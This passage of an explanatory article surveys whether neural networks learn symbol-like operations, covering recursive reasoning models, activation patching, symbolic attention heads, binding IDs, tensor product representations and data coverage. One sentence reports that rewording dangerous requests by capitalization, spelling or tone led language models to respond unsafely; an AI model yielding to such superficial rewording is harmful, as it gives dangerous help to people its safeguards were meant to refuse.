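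Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from later that year, replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a working state. In each cycle, it updates the working state six times and then the answer once. Three cycles make up a round, and training compares the answer with the correct one after each of up to 16 rounds. The network therefore learns to improve an imperfect answer without anyone specifying how. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles, and removing or changing its parts had large effects on this score.

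| Version | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of fixed connections between cells | 74.7% |
| Two cycles with two updates each | 73.7% |
| Training traces errors through the last step only | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Adding repetition helped more than deepening the network. The best design still depended on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, the version with attention scored 44.6%, compared with 29.6% for the version without it. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reached 53.8% with the Universal Reasoning Model, another looped transformer, and also credited repetition more than elaborate designs.

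The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, analyzed HRM and came to a similar conclusion. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two recurrent networks, the model did almost as well. Training the model to refine its answer over several rounds mattered much more, raising accuracy from 19% to 39%. HRM scored 32% on tasks that were not public.

The figure of 1,000 examples also excludes data augmentation. The Sudoku training set included 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle, made by renaming the digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that keep the solution valid. Renaming the digits alone can produce 362,880 versions of one puzzle. For ARC, software rotated and mirrored the grids and exchanged their colors, and the models' final answers were chosen by voting across many versions of each test grid. These steps add no programs or traces, but they require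 someone to know, for example, that the name of a digit doesn't matter in Sudoku, which the network would otherwise have to discover.

The ARC models also trained on the example pairs from the test tasks, though not on the answers to the test grids. HRM kept about three quarters of its score when it trained only on those pairs, so its performance came more from fitting those tasks than from skills carried over from others. The Sudoku results provide little evidence about longer inputs, because the best version of TRM has weights for exactly 81 cells and can't take in a larger grid.

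## Do ordinary networks form symbolic operations on their own?

The Abstractor and the ESBN can apply a rule to new objects because their designers kept relations and roles separate from the objects. Ordinary transformers have no such built-in separation, yet language models based on them often apply a rule correctly to arbitrary items. These models may have learned symbol-like operations during training, or they may reach the right answers in some less general way. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they examine the activity inside the models.

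A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Every layer adds to these vectors, and attention heads compute much of what it adds. Each layer has many heads, each with its own learned maps for attending to earlier tokens.

### Finding information and showing that a network uses it

The simplest way to look for a symbol inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activity. Suppose a network stores one number for an object's color and another for its shape, but its answer depends only on the color. A probe can still read the shape perfectly. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that finding information in a network doesn't explain how the network uses it.

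An intervention changes the network's internal activity and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the example, changing the number for shape has no effect, while changing the number for color changes the answer. With a real network, nobody knows in advance which numbers to write in, so researchers usually copy activity from another input, a technique called patching:

1. Run the network on one input and note its answer.
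2. Run it on a second input that differs in the property of interest, and save the activity.
3. Run the first input again, but replace one part of the activity with the saved version.
4. Compare the new answer with the predicted one.

The prediction has to be specific, because almost any damage to a network can change its answer. Researchers also measure effects too small to change the answer. They subtract the network's score for the original answer from its score for the predicted new answer, and calculate how much patching raises the difference. If the original answer leads by 5 points before patching and by 3 afterwards, the effect is 2 points. Each point multiplies the odds of the new answer over the original by about 2.7.

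### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used interventions to study how language models continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. Without the marks that separate the tokens, one of their prompts reads:

```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe
```

The right continuation is *ks*, because the first two lines follow the pattern ABA. If they followed ABB, it would be *ixe*. The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on which words usually occur together. Llama-3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

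Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the problem in three stages, each with its own kind of attention head.

| Kind of head | Layers | What it does with this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | matches the second *iac* to the first and marks it as an A, then does the same for *ptest* |
| Symbolic induction | middle | looks back from the end of the prompt at the last item of both complete lines, finds A each time, and predicts another A |
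| Retrieval | late | finds the token in the unfinished line that is bound to A, and outputs *ks* |

A symbol abstraction head compares tokens but passes on mainly their places in the pattern, much as the Abstractor is designed to do. A retrieval head does the reverse, using the variable (a place in the pattern) to look up a token.

To test for the variables, Yang and colleagues paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt that has the same answer. The partner of the prompt above is "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks", which also continues with *ks*. The last item of each complete line is the same in both prompts, but it is an A in one and a B in the other. They then patched activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If this activity represents the variable B, the model should now favor the item bound to B in the ABA prompt, which is *ixe*. Since *ixe* is the wrong answer to both prompts,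 the model can't get it by copying the answer from the ABB run.

Patching had the predicted effect in early layers at the last item of each complete line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished line. The effect then appeared in late layers. Patching a whole layer changed the difference in scores by up to about 1.5 points for variables and 5 for tokens. The strongest individual heads of the three kinds had effects of roughly 0.5, 1 and 1.2 points, which suggests that several heads contribute to each function.

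The heads are also necessary for the task. The model has 5,120 heads. When Yang and colleagues switched off the ones with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same result.

The variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contains some information about the particular tokens. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on completely different tokens. Part of the activity therefore represents the pattern the same way regardless of the tokens, and the patching experiments show that the model uses activity of this kind.

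Previously known induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can't solve the problem above because *ks* and *ixe* haven't occurred before. A head's score as an ordinary induction head hardly predicted its effect as a symbolic one (a correlation of 0.11). The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are summaries of the task a prompt demonstrates (a correlation of 0.86).

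Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, the same three stages appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words. However, the heads that mattered for one word relation, such as antonyms, often did not matter for another. The model seems to repeat a similar procedure with partly different heads instead of using one general mechanism for every relation.

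Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found that the three stages already work before a model becomes accurate. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none. Patches from the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens, so they must have carried something more general than particular tokens. Smaller transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also develop symbol abstraction heads, according to Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

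### How models keep track of what belongs together

Retrieval heads can find *ks* only if the model has bound *ks* to A. This is the variable-binding problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised with John, Mary, Bill and Sally. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies the problem with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name Bob's city.

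They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a shared marker, a binding ID, and adds it to their vectors:

activity at "France" = vector for France + marker for a place in pair 1

activity at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + marker for a place in pair 2

The model gives each person, such as Alice or Bob, a marker and gives that person's country a paired marker. To answer a question about Bob, it selects the country whose marker is paired with Bob's. The markers don't depend on the particular name or country, so they work like variables.

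Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activity at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average activity at the first. The countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two markers. They added this difference to the activity at "France" and subtracted it from the activity at "Thailand", which should swap the markers and leave the countries unchanged. The table gives the share of questions that a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights still answered according to the original text.

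| Change | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the markers of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the markers of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors instead | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Swapping twice as many markers restores the original pairs and almost all of the accuracy. If swapping merely damaged the model, the additional swaps should do more harm.

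Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and IDs from one task also worked in others. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that looking up a pair by its place in the order works well near the start and end of a long list but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, models also rely on the items themselves, for example using "Ann" to find what Ann loves. Binding therefore depends partly on content, which a pure system of variables would ignore.

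Models that process images have a similar mechanism. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's location as the marker. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to complete "This is an image with a red square and a". Some heads work out where the remaining object is, and later ones retrieve its features from that part of the image. Patching in the location from a mirrored image should make the model retrieve features from the left and favor "red", which is wrong for both images. The researchers used this test to identify the heads that handle location.

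Assouel and colleagues then used images with four objects, swapped the location markers of two of them, and asked the model for the color of one of those two. When they made the swap in the layers with the retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's color 93% to 99% of the time. They also traced some of the model's errors to this mechanism. The model tends to mix up features when an image has many objects or when objects share features, and correcting the activity of these heads improved its answers.

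These studies examined finished models. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, instead followed a transformer through its training. It had to find the value of a variable in a short program, for example the value of *d* after these lines:

```
a = 5
b = 2
c = b
d = c
```

The answer is 2, but to find it the network must follow *d* to *c* and *c* to *b* while ignoring *a*. At first the network guessed a number at random. It then learned shortcuts that favored variables assigned early in the program, and only later learned to follow the chain systematically. The design has no special part for variables, so the network had to learn to store and look up bindings in its ordinary vectors. Partial success is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, because a shortcut such as favoring early lines sometimes gives the right answer.

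### How one vector can hold a structure

A binding ID marks which items belong together. To represent a whole sentence or formula, a network must also represent what role each item has. In 1987, Paul Smolensky introduced a general method, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (the items) in roles (their positions), each with its own vector. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector. The results for all pairs are then added up:

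E = W( Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ ) + b, summed over all pairs i

Here fᵢ is a filler and rᵢ is its role. The weights W mix the numbers and the constant b shifts them, both in the same way for every structure.

Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sums for the pairs CA and AC are:

CA: 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC: 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

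Adding the letters without their roles would give 4 for both CA and AC, so the order would be lost. If W turns any (x, y) into (2x + y, y − x) and b is (1, 0), then CA becomes (8, −2) and AC becomes (6, 2). The letters are hard to recognize in these numbers, but subtracting b and reversing W recovers them.

This structure also makes it possible to edit one part at a time. Replacing A with B in second place adds (1, 1) to the final vector, whatever the first letter is. For example, adding (1, 1) to the vector for CA, (8, −2), gives the vector for CB, (9, −1). If a network's vectors have this structure, researchers should be able to change one item or its role without disturbing the rest.

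### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without being designed for them. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. People propose which fillers and roles an input contains.
2. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
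3. The researchers replace the network's vectors with those from the equation, and the rest of the network produces an answer from them.

If the answers stay right, the equation has captured what the network needs. They may not, because the equation is much more restricted than a neural network.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They tested four designs, including recurrent networks and transformers. The equation worked best when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task kept more than 99% of their answers right on average, and the other, a transformer that reversed lists, kept 97.3%. Giving every letter the same role worked badly for these tasks but well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, so the method doesn't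 find the original order in networks that don't need it.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. In these models, the vector for the period at the end of a sentence contains much of the information in the sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the equation's vectors worked perfectly in place of the real ones. But like a probe, this experiment only shows that another network can extract the sentence.

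To test whether a language model itself uses this structure, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the variable part of the prompt in every layer. The model had to do arithmetic, draw logical conclusions, predict the output of Python code, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object", and each token's vector had to include earlier tokens as well as its own.

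### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

McCoy and colleagues edited individual parts of the vectors, because replacing all the vectors doesn't show that the model treats their parts separately. For a sentence such as "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the equation's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and added its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The model should then respond as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

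| Edit in GPT-OSS | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause to the other noun | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase to the other noun | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Some edits required changes elsewhere in the sentence, such as making a relative clause's verb plural when the clause moved from a singular noun to a plural one. Edits that followed word order but ignored grammatical structure mostly failed, so the roles represent more than position in the text.

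McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own vector. This still worked well for replacing one word with another but much less well for moving a word to a new role. Information about a word's identity seems to stay mostly in that word's vector, while information about structure is spread across many vectors.

A network could still have stored "clever as an adjective of the subject" as a single unit unrelated to "clever" in other roles. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the equation. For example, they left out every list with C in third place, so the equation had to predict the vector for that pair from C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network stored every pair separately, the equation could do no better than chance at matching the missing letters to the gaps, which is one in six with three missing letters. It did clearly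 better than chance for all the networks except the small transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

Arithmetic is therefore the weakest case in two respects. More generally, the method requires people to propose the roles, and its equation describes the vectors without explaining how the network computes them. A short program could also solve every task in the study, so the results may not extend to looser uses of language.

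### Is this symbol processing?

Yang and colleagues think their results support both sides of the old debate. Their models learned to process symbols without a built-in mechanism for it, which contradicts the view that such a mechanism must be innate. But the models that could do the task had developed symbolic mechanisms, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. Yang and colleagues also suggest that networks can acquire these abilities only by developing such mechanisms. Their experiments don't establish this, because finding one mechanism in several similar transformers doesn't rule out others. They acknowledge that transformers have some relevant built-in parts, since attention compares tokens and separates the information used to find a token from the information it retrieves.

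McCoy and colleagues take a middle position that Smolensky called limitivism, in which networks approach a symbol system without fully becoming one. The edits worked 90.3% of the time, but they should have worked every time if GPT-OSS processed exactly the proposed symbols. The experiment with periods also supports this view. The separate network correctly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer but 96% from the equation's vectors, even though it had trained only on GPT-OSS's vectors. The equation appears to be a cleaner version of a structure that the model represents with some noise.

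Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols mainly describe the problem a mind or network has to solve. The rules of grammar, for example, specify which sentences are correct, but a network may follow them through processes that contain no such rules. In their view, neural networks now combine ideas and produce new sentences well enough to undermine the claim that only a symbolic mind could do so. They still expect the networks' internal workings to fall somewhere between real symbol systems and none at all. McCoy and Webb contributed both to this paper and to the studies that found symbolic structure, so the disagreement is partly about how exact a process must be to count as symbolic.

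*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* puts more weight on the inexactness, arguing that people learn formal rules with effort and internalize only fallible approximations of them. Adults learning something new in an experiment may follow the systematic rule only 70% to 90% of the time. By this standard, a network that is right 90% of the time is more like a person than like a computer program.

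The clearest evidence against exact symbol processing is that content sometimes affects results when it shouldn't. "All roses need water, and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is not a valid argument, but it is easy to accept because the conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues note that both people and language models make this kind of mistake. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that models may make it because their supposedly abstract variables retain information about particular tokens, but they didn't test this explanation. Griffiths and colleagues also cite cases in which changing the capitalization, spelling or tone of a dangerous request led models to respond unsafely.

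Unfamiliar content can cause failures too. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter-string analogies based on a rearranged alphabet. The models did much worse than with the normal alphabet, while people still did well. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting through the new alphabet, not with the analogy itself, and that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it was allowed to run code. These models are now several generations old, but the exchange shows that failures are hard to interpret, because a model may have the right abstract operation and still fail at another step.

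A 2020 result from Kim and Linzen seems harder to reconcile with symbolic structure. They trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If a word such as "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it later appeared as an object. A system that combined fillers and roles freely shouldn't have this problem.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop an orderly code only for the combinations it encounters in training. Their test of new pairs doesn't contradict this, because they withheld those pairs from the equation, not from the networks. The small networks had seen C in third place many times in training. The test shows that they represented this pair consistently with the others, but not that they could have handled it without seeing it in training.

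## Does network design or training data make symbolic operations appear?

Kim and Linzen's networks often made mistakes on a test called COGS when a word such as "hedgehog" moved from subject to object, partly because training stopped too soon. The researchers used early stopping, which ends training once a network no longer improves on ordinary held-out examples. Networks soon score close to 100% on those examples, so training can end while accuracy on new combinations is still rising. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned off early stopping in the original code, and accuracy on COGS rose from 35% to 65%.

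Csordás and colleagues also rescaled the vectors for words and positions, and had the network use the distance between two words instead of each word's place in the sequence. With changes like these, transformers reached 81% on COGS. On PCFG's string-editing commands, accuracy rose from 72% to 96% for new combinations and from 50% to 85% for longer commands. Using distances helped most on commands longer than those in training. When trained on SCAN commands of up to 26 actions, a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer got all the longer commands right with distances, but only 21% without them. When trained with SCAN's original limit of 22 actions, it still failed on most of the longer commands.

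All these versions scored about the same on ordinary tests. A low score on new combinations may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the network design, and a fair comparison has to change one factor at a time.

### Swapping a role and counting the flips

Li and Webb made such a comparison for the ABA and ABB patterns in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained transformers of about 90 million weights from scratch on prompts with one complete example and the first two tokens of another:

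```
cat  dog  cat    sun  moon
```

The example follows ABA, so the answer is *sun*. If the third token were *dog*, the example would follow ABB and the answer would be *moon*. The tokens in the experiment were arbitrary.

To find out whether the network represents the roles A and B separately from the tokens, Li and Webb used an intervention:

1. Average the network's activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the averages then reflects only the rule.
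2. Take a new ABA prompt. At its third token, subtract the ABA average and add the ABB average in every layer.
3. Check whether the answer changes from *sun* to *moon*.

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the answer becomes the one the other rule would give. Other wrong answers don't count. A high flip rate means the same change works whatever the tokens are.

| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
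|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that always fill the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The first row is the least informative because networks trained on 200 prompts memorized them and failed on new ones. With 100 tokens and two rules, networks answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%. Training on ten rules raised the flip rate to 95%, though those rules also had longer patterns, such as ABCBA.

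The last row shows most clearly that a network can give right answers without a symbolic mechanism. Suppose *cat* and *sun* only ever appear as A, and *dog* and *moon* only as B. The network can then answer without comparing tokens. If the third token comes from the A group, the rule must be ABA, and the answer is the first of the last two tokens. This shortcut always works on the ordinary test, and accuracy there stayed near 100% while the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%.

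Li and Webb then reversed the groups, so that tokens like *dog* and *moon* filled the A role. Networks trained with 100 tokens and completely fixed roles failed. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed even if every token had a fixed role in training, perhaps because learning the group of each of 10,000 tokens is harder than comparing tokens.

The 98% in the last row seems to conflict with the 5% in the row above, since both seem to come from networks with two rules and 100 tokens. The bias experiment used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, so longer training may explain part of the gap. With 50 or 100 tokens, networks first became accurate without a symbolic mechanism, and the flip rate rose sharply only much later. More diverse data thus made the mechanism appear sooner, but some networks trained on data with little diversity eventually developed it too.

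Network size also affected the flip rate. With 50 tokens, the usual 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it became accurate. A two-layer network with less than 1% as many weights took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% at that point. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut based on token statistics.

### Removing attention

Attention compares tokens and uses separate maps to find and retrieve them. Both features look useful for symbolic operations, so Li and Webb removed such features one at a time, using 10,000 tokens.

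| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate weights for each position | 100% |
| One shared map for finding and retrieving tokens | 100% |
| A small network in place of the built-in comparison | about 90%, varying between runs |
| No attention at all | 100% in all five runs |

The network in the last row joins all the token vectors into one long list and passes it through ordinary layers. Its flip rate also fell when roles were fixed, as the transformer's did. It needed about 40,000 training steps to become fully accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, so the design affected the speed of learning but not the result.

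A second task gave similar results. In sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to name the attribute bound to the last entity. Swapping the binding markers switched the answer to the other attribute in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. When each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell from 100% to 44%. A network without attention again reached 100%.

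These results show that attention isn't necessary for two simple tasks with short, fixed inputs. Design may still matter, since the Emergent Symbol Binding Network learned "same or different" from two characters, while the networks here needed thousands of prompts. The flip rate is also a narrow measure, because in the main task it only tests whether the network has a switch between two rules that works for any tokens. Li and Webb don't know how the network without attention carries out the operation.

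Their transformers developed only one of the three kinds of head found in language models, the symbol abstraction head. To apply the rule, they instead gradually rotated their internal vectors until the right token was where the network's answer is read out. No one has yet tested whether diverse text has the same effect on a large language model.

### How many combinations are enough?

For objects with several properties, researchers can measure the diversity of training data as coverage, the share of possible combinations it includes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties, such as a digit and its color. When each property had three values and training paired each value with two values of the other property, accuracy on digits fell by about 78% on unseen pairings. Adding images of the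 same combinations hardly helped, while increasing coverage helped much more. When training paired each value with just one value of the other property, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% with four times as many images.

| Combinations in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | features that confuse the two properties | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | features from which a probe can read both properties | 60% to 80% |
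| Over 75% | a separate vector for each value, added together | over 90% on most datasets |

The additive structure in the last row makes new combinations predictable:

vector(blue square) = vector(blue circle) + vector(red square) − vector(red circle)

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's vectors have exactly this structure, and the values' vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. But their networks had to see most of the combinations before they developed this structure. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best point in training.

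Other tasks need far less coverage. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained on a quarter of 64 robot tasks, chosen so that every relevant pair of instructions still occurred. Success on the remaining tasks was 78.2%, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. In image generation, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) likewise found that the number of different combinations mattered more than the number of images.

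Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that the share of tasks needed for training can also shrink as the number of possible tasks grows. They built each task by adding up a few of many modules and trained ordinary networks without attention on some of the tasks. Larger networks generalized better. Training had to include every module, and the modules couldn't fall into separate groups that were never combined. The researchers also proved that the number of units a network needs to represent all the tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing the tasks would take exponentially more.

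In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) reported a less favorable result for transformers trained to look up a pair of symbols in one random table, then look up the result and a third symbol in another. The number of training examples needed grew at least with the square of the number of symbols, so doubling the symbols required at least four times as many examples. Making the network 20 times as large did not change the number of examples needed.

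Chang and colleagues explain this through substitution. A network that only matches patterns can substitute one fragment for another if both gave the same results in the same surroundings during training. Random tables have no other regularity. In the study by Redhardt and colleagues, the modules combine by simple addition, which probably explains why their networks needed less coverage.

### When a new program is an old task

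Coverage can also make a test easier than it looks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing these in the reverse order. If training includes only the first order, a test on the second uses a new program, but the model only has to compute a function it was already trained on.

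Pruthi and colleagues grouped programs by what they do. Transformers trained only on answers scored 70% when every test program had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. With random letter-substitution tables, where no two programs did the same thing, they scored 0% even on two-step programs.

Transformers trained on the intermediate results stayed close to 100% on the same programs, which is strong evidence that these results help a network reuse operations. But their accuracy still fell when training coverage was poor, with operations appearing in different places in training and in the test.

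### More views of the same objects

Training can also become more varied without new instructions. Hill and colleagues first showed the effect of adding more words. They trained an agent in a simulated room to "find a box" or to find something that is "not a box". The room held two objects, so a random guess would be right half the time.

| Words used with "not" in training | Accuracy on new words |
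|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

With six words, the agent tended to go to the object it should have avoided. It had probably learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects.

Hill and colleagues then kept the instructions the same and changed what the agent saw. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. It succeeded 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above, 60% when the view moved with the agent, and 63% in a three-dimensional room. In another task, a network that classified still images got 80% of new pairings of color and shape right, while a nearly identical network that controlled a moving agent got all of them right. The moving agent saw each object from many angles, which Hill and colleagues call implicit data augmentation.

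Data augmentation usually means making new training examples from existing ones. In 2020, Jacob Andreas proposed swapping phrases that appear in the same contexts. Because "walk" and "jump" both appear in SCAN as complete commands, the method can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice" and change the actions to match. It needs no grammar, but it assumes that phrases interchangeable in one place are interchangeable elsewhere. According to Chang and colleagues, this kind of augmentation improves generalization by extending the coverage of the training data.

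### Practice at learning new rules

Training can go further and change the meanings of words all the time. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, called their version meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. They divided training into 100,000 episodes, each with its own small language. An episode gives the network up to 14 study examples, such as these:

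| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

The network then has to answer queries such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug". *Kiki* reverses the order of the parts around it, so the answer is blue, green, red, green. In another episode, *dax* might mean blue or be the word for repeating something, so memorizing meanings is useless. Training favors weights that let the network work out each language from its examples. The weights stay fixed during the test.

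Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the queries right. The network, a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights, got 82.4% right when they sampled its answers. Its best run made no mistakes when they always took its most probable answer. For outputs longer than those in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni replaced some correct outputs during training with typical human errors, at about the human rate.

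For SCAN and COGS, they created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type. The table shows error rates.

| Test | Same transformer, ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | – | 100% |
| COGS, new sentence structures | – | 100% |

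Shuffling words by type takes little work, but someone has to know that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". An ordinary learner doesn't get that information in the "jump" split. Shuffling also creates no new sentence structures, which fits the complete failure in the last two rows.

### Is a hand-written grammar program supervision?

The network trained on artificial languages receives only instructions and their outputs, not the rules that connect them. But people wrote a meta-grammar, a set of rules for generating grammars, and software used those grammars to compute every output. One could therefore object that MLC is another form of program supervision.

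The objection needs some care, because programs also generate CLEVR's answers, and FiLM still counts as trained on answers alone. However, FiLM only has to answer questions from CLEVR's grammar, while MLC is meant to give a network a general ability to combine what it has just learned. The meta-grammar fixes in advance what there is to combine. Every function takes one or two arguments, its name always follows the first argument, and every simple word stands for exactly one symbol.

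Lake and Baroni acknowledge that MLC works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but they reply that people's systematicity may also come from incentives and practice. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and mathematics and logic take years of schooling. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) adds that the network handles combinations it has never seen within an episode, but the episode itself is of a familiar kind. Human compositionality might likewise be a skill that earlier learning has built into the brain.

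This reply is convincing only if the skill is reliable within the range of cases the network practiced. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already found several failures before *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill in detail. Of the 200 languages in the original validation set, only one included a form of rule that was absent from training. The researchers retrained the transformer and gave it harder cases.

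| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New languages from the same meta-grammar | 95.2% |
| Rules that join familiar left and right sides in new pairs | 95% |
| Rules with, for example, three arguments | 13% to 45% |
| Both parts of a three-step chain, asked separately | 98.8% |
| The whole chain | 0% |

The chains combined a function *f*, which reverses two parts, with a function *g*, which keeps their order. The network could apply each function, but when a query required *f*, *g* and *f* again, it usually answered as if all three were *f*. The functions and query length were within its training range, so Lake and Baroni's concession about unfamiliar episodes doesn't apply to this failure. Accuracy also fell from 98.4% for two-word inputs to 64.5% for eight-word inputs, although training included both lengths.

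*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended MLC to colored-grid puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues point out that accuracy on three-step combinations in these puzzles fell from 87% to 21% when the training data included no two-step combinations.

So the objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, but not about its form. Nobody gives the network a program for any query, but people choose the kinds of rule it practices, much as they choose the operations in a DSL. The network can learn the rules of a new language from a few examples, which a hand-written executor can't do by itself, but it is much less reliable than an executor at chaining those rules.

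A richer meta-grammar might help, since Li and Webb's networks developed symbolic mechanisms sooner when they trained on more rules. Willkomm and colleagues agree that broader training may extend the range of rules a network can handle, but they don't expect it to guarantee success beyond that range. They also note that nobody has tested whether people would do better on the chains the network got wrong.
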